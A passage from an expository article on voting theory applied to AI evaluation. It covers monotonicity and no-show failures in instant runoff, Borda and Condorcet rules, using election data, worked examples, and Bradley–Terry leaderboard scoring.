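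Gaining votes can make Kiss lose only if the gain is between 8% and 12% of all ballots. If fewer than 744 of Wright's supporters switch to Kiss, Wright stays in the final and Kiss wins. If more than 1,084 switch, Kiss has caught up with Montroll and can no longer lose outright.

Alaska filled its seat in the US House of Representatives by instant runoff in August 2022. The candidates were Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Begich and Palin. These are the ballots as counted by Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*:

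| First choice | Peltola second | Begich second | Palin second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 47,407 | 4,645 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Begich | 15,467 | – | 27,053 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 3,652 | 34,049 | – | 21,272 | 58,973 |

Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. If 6,000 of the voters who named only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have had 52,973 first places and been eliminated. Begich would then have picked up 34,049 ballots from Palin and beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. The smallest number of changed ballots that produces this result is 5,164, or 2.7% of the total.

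In both elections the eliminated candidate was the Condorcet winner. Montroll and Begich each had about 29% of the first-place votes, and each was the second choice of many people who ranked someone else first. Miller proves that if no voter ranks the middle candidate last, a three-way race can be vulnerable only when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. Both electorates came close to this pattern, though some voters in each ranked the middle candidate last. An answer that few judges rank first and few rank last would be in the same position.

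Graham-Squire and McCune think this should worry people very little, for FairVote's reason that voters could hardly plan such a manoeuvre. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, reply that nobody has to plan it. Debates, endorsements and scandals can move votes in the last week of a campaign. Nobody can rule out from the ballots that 6,000 people switched from Peltola to Palin just before election day and thereby put Peltola in Congress. AI judges' rankings can shift in the same way when a developer edits the judging prompt.

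After the 2009 election, Burlington replaced instant runoff with an ordinary vote followed by a separate runoff, which, as Miller remarks, "has the same problem but hides it better". Voters in a two-stage election never write down a full ranking, so nobody can rerun the count to check for the problem.

### Counts from Scotland and the United States

The largest search covers Scottish local government. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, examined 1,079 elections. Thirty of them filled one seat by instant runoff. The other 1,049 filled several by the single transferable vote, in which a candidate who reaches a quota takes a seat and passes any surplus votes on. The search looked for four kinds of anomaly:

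| Anomaly | What happens | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | A winner rises on some ballots and loses | 23 |
| Downward | A loser falls on some ballots and wins | 17 |
| No-show | Some voters stay at home, and a candidate they prefer replaces a winner | 39 |
| Committee size | A candidate who would win with fewer seats loses with more | 9 |

Some elections had more than one kind, and 62 had at least one. Upward failures occurred in 2.1% of the elections.

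Only one of the 62 elections filled a single seat, a by-election in Perth in 2017. Barrett dropped out with 1,733 first-place votes, and Coates, who had 1,762, went on to beat Leitch. If 151 of the voters who named only Leitch had put Coates first, Leitch would have dropped out instead, one vote behind Barrett, and Barrett would have beaten Coates by 2,353 to 2,009.

The multi-seat results apply less directly to a developer who wants one answer, because surplus votes cause failures that single-winner elections don't have. In one West Lothian ward, removing ten ballots changes who gets the last seat only because it shrinks the surplus that one winner passes on. The committee-size anomaly is relevant to anyone who builds shortlists. In a Moray ward in 2017, the candidate who would have won a single seat would not have been among the winners of three. A developer who used this method to shortlist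 three answers could likewise lose the answer that the method would pick as the single best.

Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. Three were vulnerable to an upward failure (Burlington, Alaska and a 2021 Minneapolis council race) and two to a downward one. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) combines ballots from 361 American, Scottish and professional-association single-winner elections and reports five documented upward failures, three downward failures and two no-shows.

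They themselves searched for a different perverse response, in which new voters who rank a losing candidate last make that candidate win, and found it in 12 of the 361 elections. In a Minneapolis council race in 2023, Stevenson lost to Jenkins by 38 votes. Another 3,000 ballots with White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last would have pushed Jenkins into third place and given Stevenson the seat.

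### What the monotone rules give up

A city that wanted to rule out upward and downward failures could use the Borda count. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of it to 421 American elections. The versions differ in how steeply the points rise towards first place and in what they give to candidates a voter leaves unranked. All five choose Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska. For comparison, Fox and Bruyns quote the instant-runoff rates from the study of 182 elections:

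| Failure | Instant runoff | Borda versions, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the winner makes it lose | 1.6% | 0% |
| Lowering a loser makes it win | 1.1% | 0% |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 1.1% | 2.6% to 5.5% |
| Removing losing candidates changes the winner | 1.6% | 3.3% to 9.6% |
| Voters gain by ranking fewer candidates | 0.5% | 0% to 46.6% |
| Voters gain by moving a compromise candidate to the top | 3.8% | 10% to 20.4% |

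Fox and Bruyns warn that the two sets of elections are not directly comparable. If anything, the difference favors Borda. Instant runoff can't produce any of these failures when a candidate has an outright majority. The 182 elections exclude every such race, while more than half of the 421 had a majority winner. Instant runoff's rates would be even lower if both rules were compared over the same elections.

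The last two rows describe voters who misreport their preferences, which matters less for AI judges unless somebody tunes a judge to favour a particular model. The two rows above them matter for any panel. In a 2022 Alaska state house race, for example, Vance had 52% of the first places, but two of the five versions of Borda chose Flora, whom many voters opposed to Vance ranked first or second. Without the third candidate, Bryant, both versions choose Vance. Under Borda, then, an answer never loses because judges ranked it higher, but the result more often depends on which losing answers were in the comparison.

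### Why the estimates run from near zero to a half

An earlier study of elections in Burlington, San Francisco and Alameda County found only one upward failure, in Burlington. McCune and Graham-Squire quote the study's rates for that single case, which made up 0.7% of all 135 elections, 2.7% of the 37 that went past the first round, and 7.7% of the 13 competitive races with three candidates.

Estimates from mathematical models vary for much the same reason. Miller reports that Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg calculated in 1996 that 4.5% of three-candidate elections are vulnerable to an upward failure if every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. *The Australian Vote* (2025) gets 2.1% from a model in which one candidate has an outright majority three times out of four. Miller also cites simulations that put the rate at 12.2% if each voter picks a ranking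 at random. McCune and Wilson explain in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) that this last model gives such high figures because, with many voters, all six rankings are about equally common, so nearly every election is close to a three-way tie.

An election with an outright majority can't be vulnerable, so it helps to leave those out:

| Model | Elections without a majority | Vulnerable, of all elections | Vulnerable, of those without a majority |
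|---|---|---|---|
| *The Australian Vote* | 25% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Lepelley and colleagues | 44% | 4.5% | 10.3% |
| Random rankings | Nearly 100% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

The models disagree by a factor of almost six about all elections and by less than half about the contested ones.

The rate rises further as the race gets closer. Miller counts a race as competitive if all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first-place votes. In Miller's simulations, 10% to 15% of elections are vulnerable just past that threshold, and about 45% are when the three candidates are nearly tied. Ornstein and Norman (2014), whose results Miller also reports, represented voters and candidates as points on a plane and found upward vulnerability in 15% to 51% of competitive races.

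In real elections, too, the rate rises as contests get closer. Miller studied 2,642 English parliamentary contests from 1992 to 2010, using surveys to fill in second choices. Only 1% to 2% were vulnerable, but 95% weren't competitive, and among the very closest the rate approached or exceeded one half. Among the Scottish multi-seat elections where the weakest of three contenders had at least half as many votes as the strongest in some round, 7% showed some kind of anomaly. Where the weakest had at least 95% as many, 13 of 43 elections did, or 30%.

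The 182 American elections all lacked a majority, yet only 1.6% were vulnerable to an upward failure, against 8% to 12% in the models, so closeness doesn't explain everything. One reason for the gap is that the third candidate in a real election is usually much weaker than the second. Incomplete ballots may be another. In Scottish wards with seven or more candidates, the average voter ranks fewer than half of them, and a ballot that names only eliminated candidates can't help anyone in the final round.

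McCune and Graham-Squire suspect that short ballots make anomalies rarer but say that nobody knows by how much. The nearest evidence comes from McCune and Wilson's 361 elections. When they filled in the short ballots in proportion to the full ballots with the same first choice, the number of elections in which a losing candidate could win because of new ballots ranking that candidate last rose from 12 to 23. Developers usually tell AI judges to rank every option, so on this point election data may understate the risk.

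### Searching a set of rankings for a failure

With three options and complete rankings, no search is needed, because Miller's exact conditions for an upward failure settle the matter. With more options there is no known test of this kind, so researchers look for a change that does the damage. McCune and Graham-Squire's program for upward failures works through the count round by round, and it needs nothing except rankings. Suppose a log holds 21 AI judges' rankings of four drafts:

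| Judges | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 6 | P, Q, R, S |
| 5 | Q, R, P, S |
| 3 | Q, P, R, S |
| 6 | R, P, Q, S |
| 1 | S, P, Q, R |

The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the count and note the winner and the order of elimination. S drops out with one first place, then R with six, and P beats Q by 13 to 8.
2. In the first round, ask whether P could take enough first places from Q or R to make that draft drop out instead of S. It would need all eight of Q's or all six of R's, and either would give P a majority, so nothing can go wrong here.
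3. Remove S and ask the same question about the next round, where P has seven first places, Q eight and R six. Q drops out instead of R if P takes three from it. P then has ten, one short of a majority, so the change is worth trying.
4. Choose the rankings to change, starting with those that have P second. The three judges who ranked Q, P, R, S now rank P first.
5. Rerun the whole count. S drops out, then Q with five first places, and R beats P by 11 to 10. The search has found a failure.
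6. Restore the original rankings and go on to any remaining rivals and rounds. Check every hit against the full log, since the Scottish program gave a few false alarms.

The order in step 4 matters because those three judges already preferred P to R. Promoting P on their rankings therefore removes Q without helping P against R.

McCune and Graham-Squire also wrote a cruder program that changed ballots in small batches. It found no upward or downward failures that the first program had missed. The computing took several weeks on a few machines, and they checked every reported failure by hand. They can't guarantee that they found every failure, so their counts are minimums.

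A log of judges' rankings is small enough to check exhaustively. If identical rankings count as interchangeable, there are exactly 1,175 ways to raise P on some of the 21 rankings, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Two make P lose, and two more leave Q and R tied for last place, so the tie-break decides the outcome. The log can therefore be called "vulnerable" even though almost all of these changes are harmless. But the 1,175 changes aren't equally likely. The dangerous ones need three judges to swap their top two drafts, which might happen if an edited prompt made judges like P slightly more.

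Unlike an election office, a developer can rerun the same judges, or run them with the new prompt, to see which rankings change and how often they change together. An audit could therefore report how often P loses after gaining support, as well as whether such a loss is possible.

### From electorates to panels of judges

No study seems to have counted monotonicity failures in the rankings of AI evaluators, so any rate has to be inferred from elections and voting models. A panel of five or nine judges is nearly safe, because a failure with three options requires at least 17 rankings. This no longer holds when the options are whole AI models and every test prompt supplies a ranking, since a thousand prompts produce about as many rankings as a small Scottish ward has ballots.

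The problem is probably worse for AI, because the options are often samples from one model or successive versions of it, and three-way near-ties should be more common than in elections. If so, the rates for the tightest races are a better guide than the 1% or 2% for elections in general. But those rates assume that judges' preferences vary about as much as the simulated voters'. If most judges rank the same option first, it wins outright and the problem does not arise.

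There is some evidence that judges do move together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, when nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. This could make monotonicity failures either less or more likely. Shared opinions produce more outright majorities, which are safe from these failures. But a failure needs several evaluators to make the same change, and judges with the same habits are more likely to do that than 744 separate voters in Burlington.

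Elections and AI evaluation differ most in how often they are repeated. A city chooses a mayor every few years. A company that uses a large panel to pick answers to 100,000 prompts would face 1,600 vulnerable decisions at the American rate of 1.6%, though only some of them would ever go wrong. Miller notes that voters would normally see a failure only if a recount produced a slightly different set of ballots to compare with the first. A developer can make a similar comparison every time they update a judge and score the same outputs again.

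To use that advantage, the developer has to keep the full rankings, not just the winners. McCune and Wilson's later study reduced 416 real elections to their last three candidates. In 103 of them, the ballots could be divided into two groups that would each elect the same candidate, although that candidate lost when all the ballots were counted together. Most of those divisions are artificial, and when the groups had to follow precinct boundaries, this happened in nine of 304 elections. But two batches of judges can in principle both choose draft P even though it loses when their rankings are combined, and a record of the two winners would not show this.

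## Adding a judge to a panel that decides by pairwise majorities

Under instant runoff, a winning answer can lose because an evaluator moves it up, but not because a new judge ranks it first, since the new ranking leaves every rival's count unchanged. Under most rules that decide by head-to-head majorities, a winning answer can lose when a new judge ranks it first, but not when an existing evaluator moves it up.

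### Benchmarks as voters

Researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators proposed such rules for comparing AI models. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each benchmark task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it. They call this Voting-as-Evaluation. It needs only the order of the models on each task, so nobody has to decide how many points in a card game are worth one point in web shopping. Of the nine voting rules they tried, four return a definite ranking and always put the Condorcet winner first if there is one:

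| Rule | How it ranks the models |
|---|---|
| Copeland | Counts how many rivals each model beats head to head, with half a point for a tie |
| Kemeny | Tries every possible ranking and keeps the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgments |
| Ranked pairs | Goes through the head-to-head victories from the largest margin down, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted |
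| Schulze | Links victories into chains, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and puts X above Y if the best chain from X to Y is stronger than the best one back |

AgentBench tested 25 language models from 2023 on eight tasks, such as database queries and online shopping. GPT-4 came first on seven of the tasks, and every voting rule ranked it first overall. Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze also agreed on the next five places.

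The choice of rule mattered more on HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford. Across 39 test scenarios, code-davinci-002 beat every other model head to head but didn't reach the top ten under Borda. This is probably because not every model had results for every scenario, and a model earns no Borda points on scenarios where it wasn't tested.

Lanctot and colleagues compare the rules on three main properties. Condorcet consistency means choosing the Condorcet winner. Clone consistency means that near-duplicates of a model don't change the outcome. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters both choose X, the combined group does too. An appendix adds two properties about removing options, but the comparison doesn't include monotonicity or participation.

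Population consistency is the property most relevant to adding a judge. If the panel chooses X and a new judge ranks X first, a population-consistent rule must keep X as the winner, because the new judge counts as a group of one that also chooses X. Borda has this property, but Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze lack it, as does every deterministic rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries, which Lanctot and colleagues recommend, avoid this conflict by returning probabilities. A rule that lacks the property doesn't necessarily let new supporters hurt the winner. Instant runoff lacks it, for example, but adding judges who rank the winner first never makes that winner lose.

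### Why moving a model up is safe

When an evaluator moves X up, X's margins over the options it passes grow, and the margins between its rivals don't change. That is enough to make all four rules monotone, leaving tie-breaks aside:

- **Copeland:** X can only gain wins, and its rivals can only lose them.
- **Kemeny:** If X passes three options, every ranking with X on top gains three agreements. No other ranking can gain more, so X stays on top of the best one.
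- **Schulze:** A chain that starts at X involves X only in its first victory, so it can only get stronger. A chain that ends at X can only get weaker.
- **Ranked pairs:** X wins because the rule rejects every defeat of X. A larger victory for X enters the ranking earlier, but it can only block a victory that would complete a cycle through X. Any such cycle includes a defeat of X, which the rule rejects anyway.

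### Two new judges rank A first, and A loses

A new judge also changes the margins between X's rivals. A scaled-down version of a standard example for ranked pairs has 13 judges and four models:

| Judges | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |

Two more judges then join, and both rank the models A, B, C, D.

| Victory | Margin with 13 judges | Margin with 15 judges |
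|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5 | 7 |
| B over C | 5 | 7 |
| D over B | 5 | 3 |
| C over D | 3 | 5 |
| B over A | 3 | 1 |
| C over A | 3 | 1 |

With 13 judges, the three largest victories give the ranking A, D, B, C. The other three contradict it, so the rule rejects them and A wins. With 15 judges, the rule accepts A over D, B over C and C over D. D's victory over B would now complete a cycle, so the rule rejects it. B's and C's victories over A no longer cause a conflict, so the rule accepts them. The final ranking is B, C, A, D, so adding two judges who think A is the best model has moved it from first place to third.

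Before the new judges were added, A outranked B only because A beat D and D beat B. The new judges reduced A's defeat by B from 3 to 1, but they also ranked D last, so the chain through D no longer kept B below A. If they had ranked A first and left the other three models tied, only A's margins would have changed, so the argument for monotonicity would apply and A would have won. Under all four rules, adding a judge who votes this way can't make a winning model lose. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* calls this weaker guarantee bullet-vote positive involvement. The harm therefore comes entirely from how the new judges order the models below first place.

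The same thing can happen when the developer changes the weights without adding a judge. Lanctot and colleagues present adjustable weights as an advantage of their approach. In one test on HELM, they counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each, and no model was then a Condorcet winner. Counting a task three times is the same as adding two more voters with its ranking. Suppose the 13 voters above are tasks, and two more tasks rank the models A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A. These two rankings cancel out, so A still wins. If the developer then triples the weight of the first of these two tasks, which ranks A first, B wins.

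Kemeny and Copeland can also fail in a simpler way. Suppose 11 judges rank four models:

| Judges | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |

The ranking A, C, D, B agrees with 42 of the 66 pairwise judgments and no other ranking agrees with more than 41, so A wins under Kemeny. Two new judges then join the panel, both ranking the models A, B, C, D. The best ranking becomes B, A, C, D, with 51 agreements to the old ranking's 50, so B wins.

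Here B beat A by 8 to 3, while B's worst defeats, against C and D, were only 7 to 4. If two further judges submit A, B, C, D, B beats every other model by 8 to 7 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Copeland, which had A tied with C for first place, must then drop A as well. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* gives the general argument, which goes back to Hervé Moulin and Joaquín Pérez. If B beats A by a clearly larger margin than any model beats B, adding enough judges who rank A first and B second will make B the Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner and never drops a winner when judges who rank it first are added must therefore not choose A before they join. Ranked pairs and Schulze avoid such choices, but they can still fail in subtler ways, as the example with 13 judges shows for ranked pairs.

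None of this can happen to a Condorcet winner. A judge who ranks it first only adds to its margins, so it remains the Condorcet winner and all four rules still choose it. On AgentBench, GPT-4 beat each rival on at least seven of the eight tasks, so it would still have won if a ninth task had ranked it first. A failure requires a majority cycle involving the leading models. Lanctot and colleagues found cycles in real data, but among lower-ranked models. In 33,000 conversations in which people compared 20 chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B by 2, and GPT4All-13B beat RWKV by 2. All three ranked in the bottom half.

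### Moulin's theorem

Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough evaluators, every single-winner rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one violates participation. Under any such rule, an evaluator will sometimes get a worse result by joining than by staying away, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox.

*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) gives a short proof that starts from ten judges: two rank the options A, B, D, C; three rank them B, D, C, A; three rank them C, A, B, D; and two rank them D, C, A, B. The proof assumes that some rule always picks the Condorcet winner and satisfies participation.

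1. Swapping A with D and B with C everywhere leaves this panel unchanged. It is therefore enough to consider the case where A or B wins, because the same argument with the letters swapped covers C and D.
2. Add two judges who rank the options A, B, C, D. By participation, the winner must still be A or B, since C or D would be worse for the new judges than the result without them.
3. If the winner is now A, add three judges who rank A, C, B, D. All three rank A first, so A must still win. But C now beats each of the others by 8 to 7, so the rule has to pick C.
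4. If the winner after step 2 is B, add five judges who rank B, A, C, D. B must still win. But A now beats B and C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5, so the rule has to pick A.

Either way, the rule would have to pick two different winners, so no such rule exists. This version of the proof uses up to 17 judges, while Moulin's original used 25.

Brandt and colleagues looked for the smallest panel for which the theorem holds using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. With four options, the conflict is unavoidable with 12 or more judges. For up to 11 judges, the solver constructed a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner and satisfies participation. No compact description of this rule is known, so it is given as a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins.

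### What the bound means for small panels

With four options, a panel of three to nine judges is below the bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a paradox. But avoiding one requires a rule like the one in the table, and the familiar rules fail with far fewer judges. Brandt and colleagues prove that Kemeny can violate participation with as few as four judges, however it breaks ties. Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, can do so with as few as seven.

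An example with four judges is small enough to check by hand. Suppose three judges rank four answers B > C > D > A, C > D > A > B, and D > A > B > C. The ranking that agrees with them most is C > D > A > B, so C wins under Kemeny. A fourth judge then joins with the ranking A > B > C > D. The four rankings are now symmetrical, so all four answers tie and a tie-break has to decide. If it picks D, the new judge has replaced its third choice with its last. Every tie-break has this problem, because whichever answer it picks, one of the four judges ranks that answer last and would have got a better result by staying out.

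The bound of 11 is also specific to four options. With five, there are 120 possible rankings instead of 24, and the search was too large for Brandt and colleagues to determine whether the conflict already arises with smaller panels. A developer with nine judges comparing ten models therefore can't rely on the bound, even with a specially built rule.

The problem can also arise when the panel is fixed. Peters proves in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* that under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, an evaluator can sometimes get a better result by submitting its ranking backwards. Reversing a ranking is equivalent to withdrawing it and adding its opposite, so a rule that satisfied participation would not have this flaw. With four or more options, every Condorcet rule has it for odd panels of at least 15 judges and even panels of at least 24. A bug that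 sorts one AI judge's output from worst to best could therefore move the result towards what that judge actually prefers.

### Which rules never punish a new supporter

Moulin's theorem rules out participation but not positive involvement, a weaker property that a few majority rules satisfy. Pérez in 2001 called failure of positive involvement "a common flaw" of rules that pick Condorcet winners. Pérez also described such conditions as "the minimum to require concerning the coherence in the winning set".

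| Rule | Moving the winner up never makes it lose | A new judge who ranks the winner first never makes it lose | Always picks the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland, Kemeny | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Minimax fails participation but satisfies positive involvement. With the ten judges in the proof above, B and C tie under minimax, since each has a worst defeat of 7 to 3. Adding two judges who rank A, B, C, D makes C the only winner, although they prefer B to C. If the tie-break had chosen B with the original ten judges, this violates participation. It doesn't violate positive involvement, because the new judges' favourite is A.

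Brandt and colleagues credit Pérez with identifying a second exception among the common majority rules, a rule proposed by the economist Peyton Young. According to *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Young's rule has only the mirror-image property: a new judge who ranks a losing option last can't make it win.

Minimax can choose an option that loses to every other, which is a serious drawback. If A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next by 5, and D loses to all three by 1, minimax picks D. Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle* (2020) defines a rule of the same name that avoids this. The rule discards the smallest victory in every majority cycle and chooses the options with no remaining defeat. Holliday and Pacuit prove that it satisfies positive involvement, but it sometimes leaves a tie that a single extra judge can't break.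 With four options and no equal margins, there are 1,920 essentially different patterns of head-to-head results. Split Cycle produces more than one winner in 104 of them, and minimax in none.

No rule can avoid this trade-off. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* proves that no rule can do all of the following: pick every Condorcet winner, reject every option that loses to all others, satisfy positive involvement, and let one extra voter break any tie in favour of any tied option. Allowing 10 or 100 extra voters to break the tie doesn't help. The conflict remains if the second requirement is replaced by independence from near-duplicates. This version matters more for AI evaluation, where the options are often successive versions of the same model. A developer who wants a rule that picks majority winners and never makes an option lose because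 a new evaluator ranks it first must accept either ties that extra evaluators can't always break or results that can depend on how many versions of a model are in the comparison.

### How much does another judge add?

Developers add judges because they expect a larger panel to be more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much a larger panel helps when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The study had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

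effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Five judges give 1.96, so the last four add 0.22. A tenth similar judge would add about 0.03, and no number of judges could give more than about 2.6. The best single judge was right almost exactly as often as the whole panel, and on a second dataset it was right more often, 84.2% to 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes, such as weighting each judge by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

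These judges chose labels rather than ranking models, but a test on pairwise preferences gave a similar result, 2.0 effective votes. A tenth judge may therefore add very little new information, yet it changes every margin by one, just as an independent judge would. In a close cycle, that can change the winner.

As with instant runoff, failures are less likely when judges have similar opinions, here because similar rankings usually produce a Condorcet winner. The risk is greatest when a developer adds a judge whose opinions differ from the panel's, which is also the best way to gain information. Before adding the judge, the developer can check whether any model beats all the others. If none does, the developer can count the rankings with and without the new judge to see whether adding it made its favourite lose.

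## Model leaderboards built from pairwise votes

A new judge who ranks every model can hurt their own favourite by how they order the others. A vote on a public leaderboard usually compares only two models. If the leaderboard turns these votes into Bradley–Terry scores, an extra win can't lower a model's score or rank.

The best-known leaderboard of this kind started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to late October 2026, lists separate leaderboards for text, code, images, video and other uses. A newer leaderboard for agents relies partly on behaviour, such as how often users have to correct a model, but the text leaderboard still uses a Bradley–Terry fit.

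### From votes to scores

The likelihood of a set of scores is the product, over all votes, of the chance that the scores gave to the actual result. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. With a small penalty on large scores, the fit minimises

loss = Σ over votes of log(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)) + (λ/2) × Σ over models of score²

Without the penalty, a model that won all its votes would get an infinite score. The penalty also makes the scores add up to zero. Arena describes its fit as a logistic regression with a similar penalty. It normally multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings and changes nothing else.

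LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is the published code behind the leaderboards. It gives each model a score and a 95% confidence interval. LMArena ranks the models by score and also derives a rank spread, from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMArena used to show only this best place, which favoured new models with few votes and wide intervals. A model could drop several places just because more votes had narrowed its interval.

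### Why an extra win cannot hurt

Suppose users have compared three models. A beat B by 12 votes to 8, B beat C by 12 to 8, and A beat C by 7 to 3. Further votes then come in, all of them wins for B over A. With λ = 0.1, the scores are:

| Votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 50 | 0.409 | 0.000 | −0.409 |
| One more win for B over A | 0.358 | 0.040 | −0.398 |
| Six more wins for B over A | 0.157 | 0.199 | −0.356 |

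B rises each time and passes A after the sixth win. C also rises, although it received no new votes, but it rises less than B. This pattern holds for any number of models, for the following reasons:

1. Picture each model as a weight at the height of its score. The second derivatives of the loss are the same as those of a network of springs, with one spring between every two models that have met. Its stiffness is n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of votes between them and p is the predicted chance that one beats the other. The penalty adds a weak spring of stiffness λ between each weight and zero. A network of resistors obeys the same equations.
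2. An extra win for X over Y pushes X up and Y down with equal force. The force is one minus the chance that the scores had given to that result, so an expected win counts for little.
3. The other models move only because springs pull on them. Each one moves by a weighted average of zero and its neighbours' movements, so none of them can rise further than X. Y can't either, since the vote pushes it down.
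4. X therefore rises at least as much as every other model. Since the scores still add up to zero, X can't fall.
5. The springs change stiffness as the scores move. But the push can be applied a little at a time, and the argument holds at every stage.

In the example, the springs from B to A and from B to C each have a stiffness of about 4.8, and the spring from A to C has a stiffness of about 2.1. C rises with B because its spring to B is stiffer than its spring to A.

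*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proved that an extra win always raises the winner's score. The proof uses the fact that a push on one model's score moves that score further than any other. The theorem covers data in which each pair meets at most once, and *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* extends it to repeated votes. Bareilles and colleagues proved the stronger result that the winner's lead over every other model grows or stays the same, so the winner can't lose a place. If a system converts these scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, the winner's probability can't fall either.

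The guarantee covers clear wins. Fageot and colleagues also allow graded votes, such as "slightly better", and a weak vote for X can lower its score. This happens when the scores predict that X will beat Y easily but a new vote puts X only slightly ahead. Strengthening an existing vote for X still always raises its score. Fageot and colleagues also show that one vote can change the scores only by a limited amount, which shrinks as the penalty grows. This limits the effect of misclicks on a public website.

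### Corrections for style and position

Arena's fit has two additions that these proofs don't cover. One, in use since July 2025, gives battles less weight the more often they appear, so that popular pairings don't dominate. If this gives every pair of models the same fixed total weight, the argument still works, because an extra win raises X's share of the votes against Y and changes nothing else. Weights that depend on how often each model appears would need a separate proof, since an extra vote for X could reduce the weight of X's other wins.

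The other addition is a set of correction terms. For its style-controlled leaderboards, Arena estimates how much features such as style affect votes and adjusts the scores for them. In May 2026 it also added corrections for battles that interrupt an ordinary chat, after finding that users favoured the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

With a correction of this kind, a win can lower the winner's score. Suppose X and Y meet 20 times, and X always writes more. X wins seven of the ten battles in which its answer is 100 words longer, and six of the ten in which it is 200 words longer. Without the penalty, a fit with a term for length reproduces both win rates exactly. In this fit, extra length lowers the chance of winning, and X would lead Y by 1.29 if their answers were equally long. X then wins another battle with an answer 200 words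 longer. The estimated harm from length shrinks, so the fit compensates X less for its longer answers, and X's lead at equal length falls to 1.13.

This is statistically reasonable, because the new vote is evidence about length. But X's developer would see the model win a vote and lose points. Arena has published its code and part of its data, so outsiders could check how often this happens there. Reward models that score answers entirely by their features have a broader version of the problem.

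### Which model comes first

A monotone rule can still put the wrong model on top, because monotonicity concerns only how the ranking responds to a vote. When every pair has the same number of votes, plain Bradley–Terry scores rank models in the same order as the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues showed for reward models. The penalty doesn't change this order, because it only adds λ times a model's score to its predicted wins, and that term also rises with the score.

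*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people who rank three colours in the same pattern as the painkiller drafts. Three of the five rank blue first, but red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red also has the highest Bradley–Terry score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as a reason to replace Bradley–Terry fitting in training with a rule that follows the majority.

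The Borda order is easier to justify for a leaderboard than for a training method, because few users would agree that a model liked by 51% and hated by 49% is the best for everybody. But the order depends on which other models are in the comparison, which is a problem for leaderboards.

### Near-copies and bystanders

In the colour example, red would lose to blue without green, just as the third painkiller draft decided which of the other two won. All five people rank green directly below red, as they might rank a slightly worse version of red, so adding a near-copy of red is enough to put red first.

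Near-copies can also change the order of two unrelated models. Suppose B beats A in 55% of their battles, A beats C in 68% and B beats C in 60%. With every pair weighted equally, B's average win rate is 57.5% and A's is 56.5%, so B ranks higher. C's developer then releases an update that performs exactly like C. A's average rises to 60.3% and B's to 58.3%, so A moves ahead, although users still prefer B to A. If the win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the update would not change the order of A and B. The problem arises when some models do unusually well or badly against a particular family.

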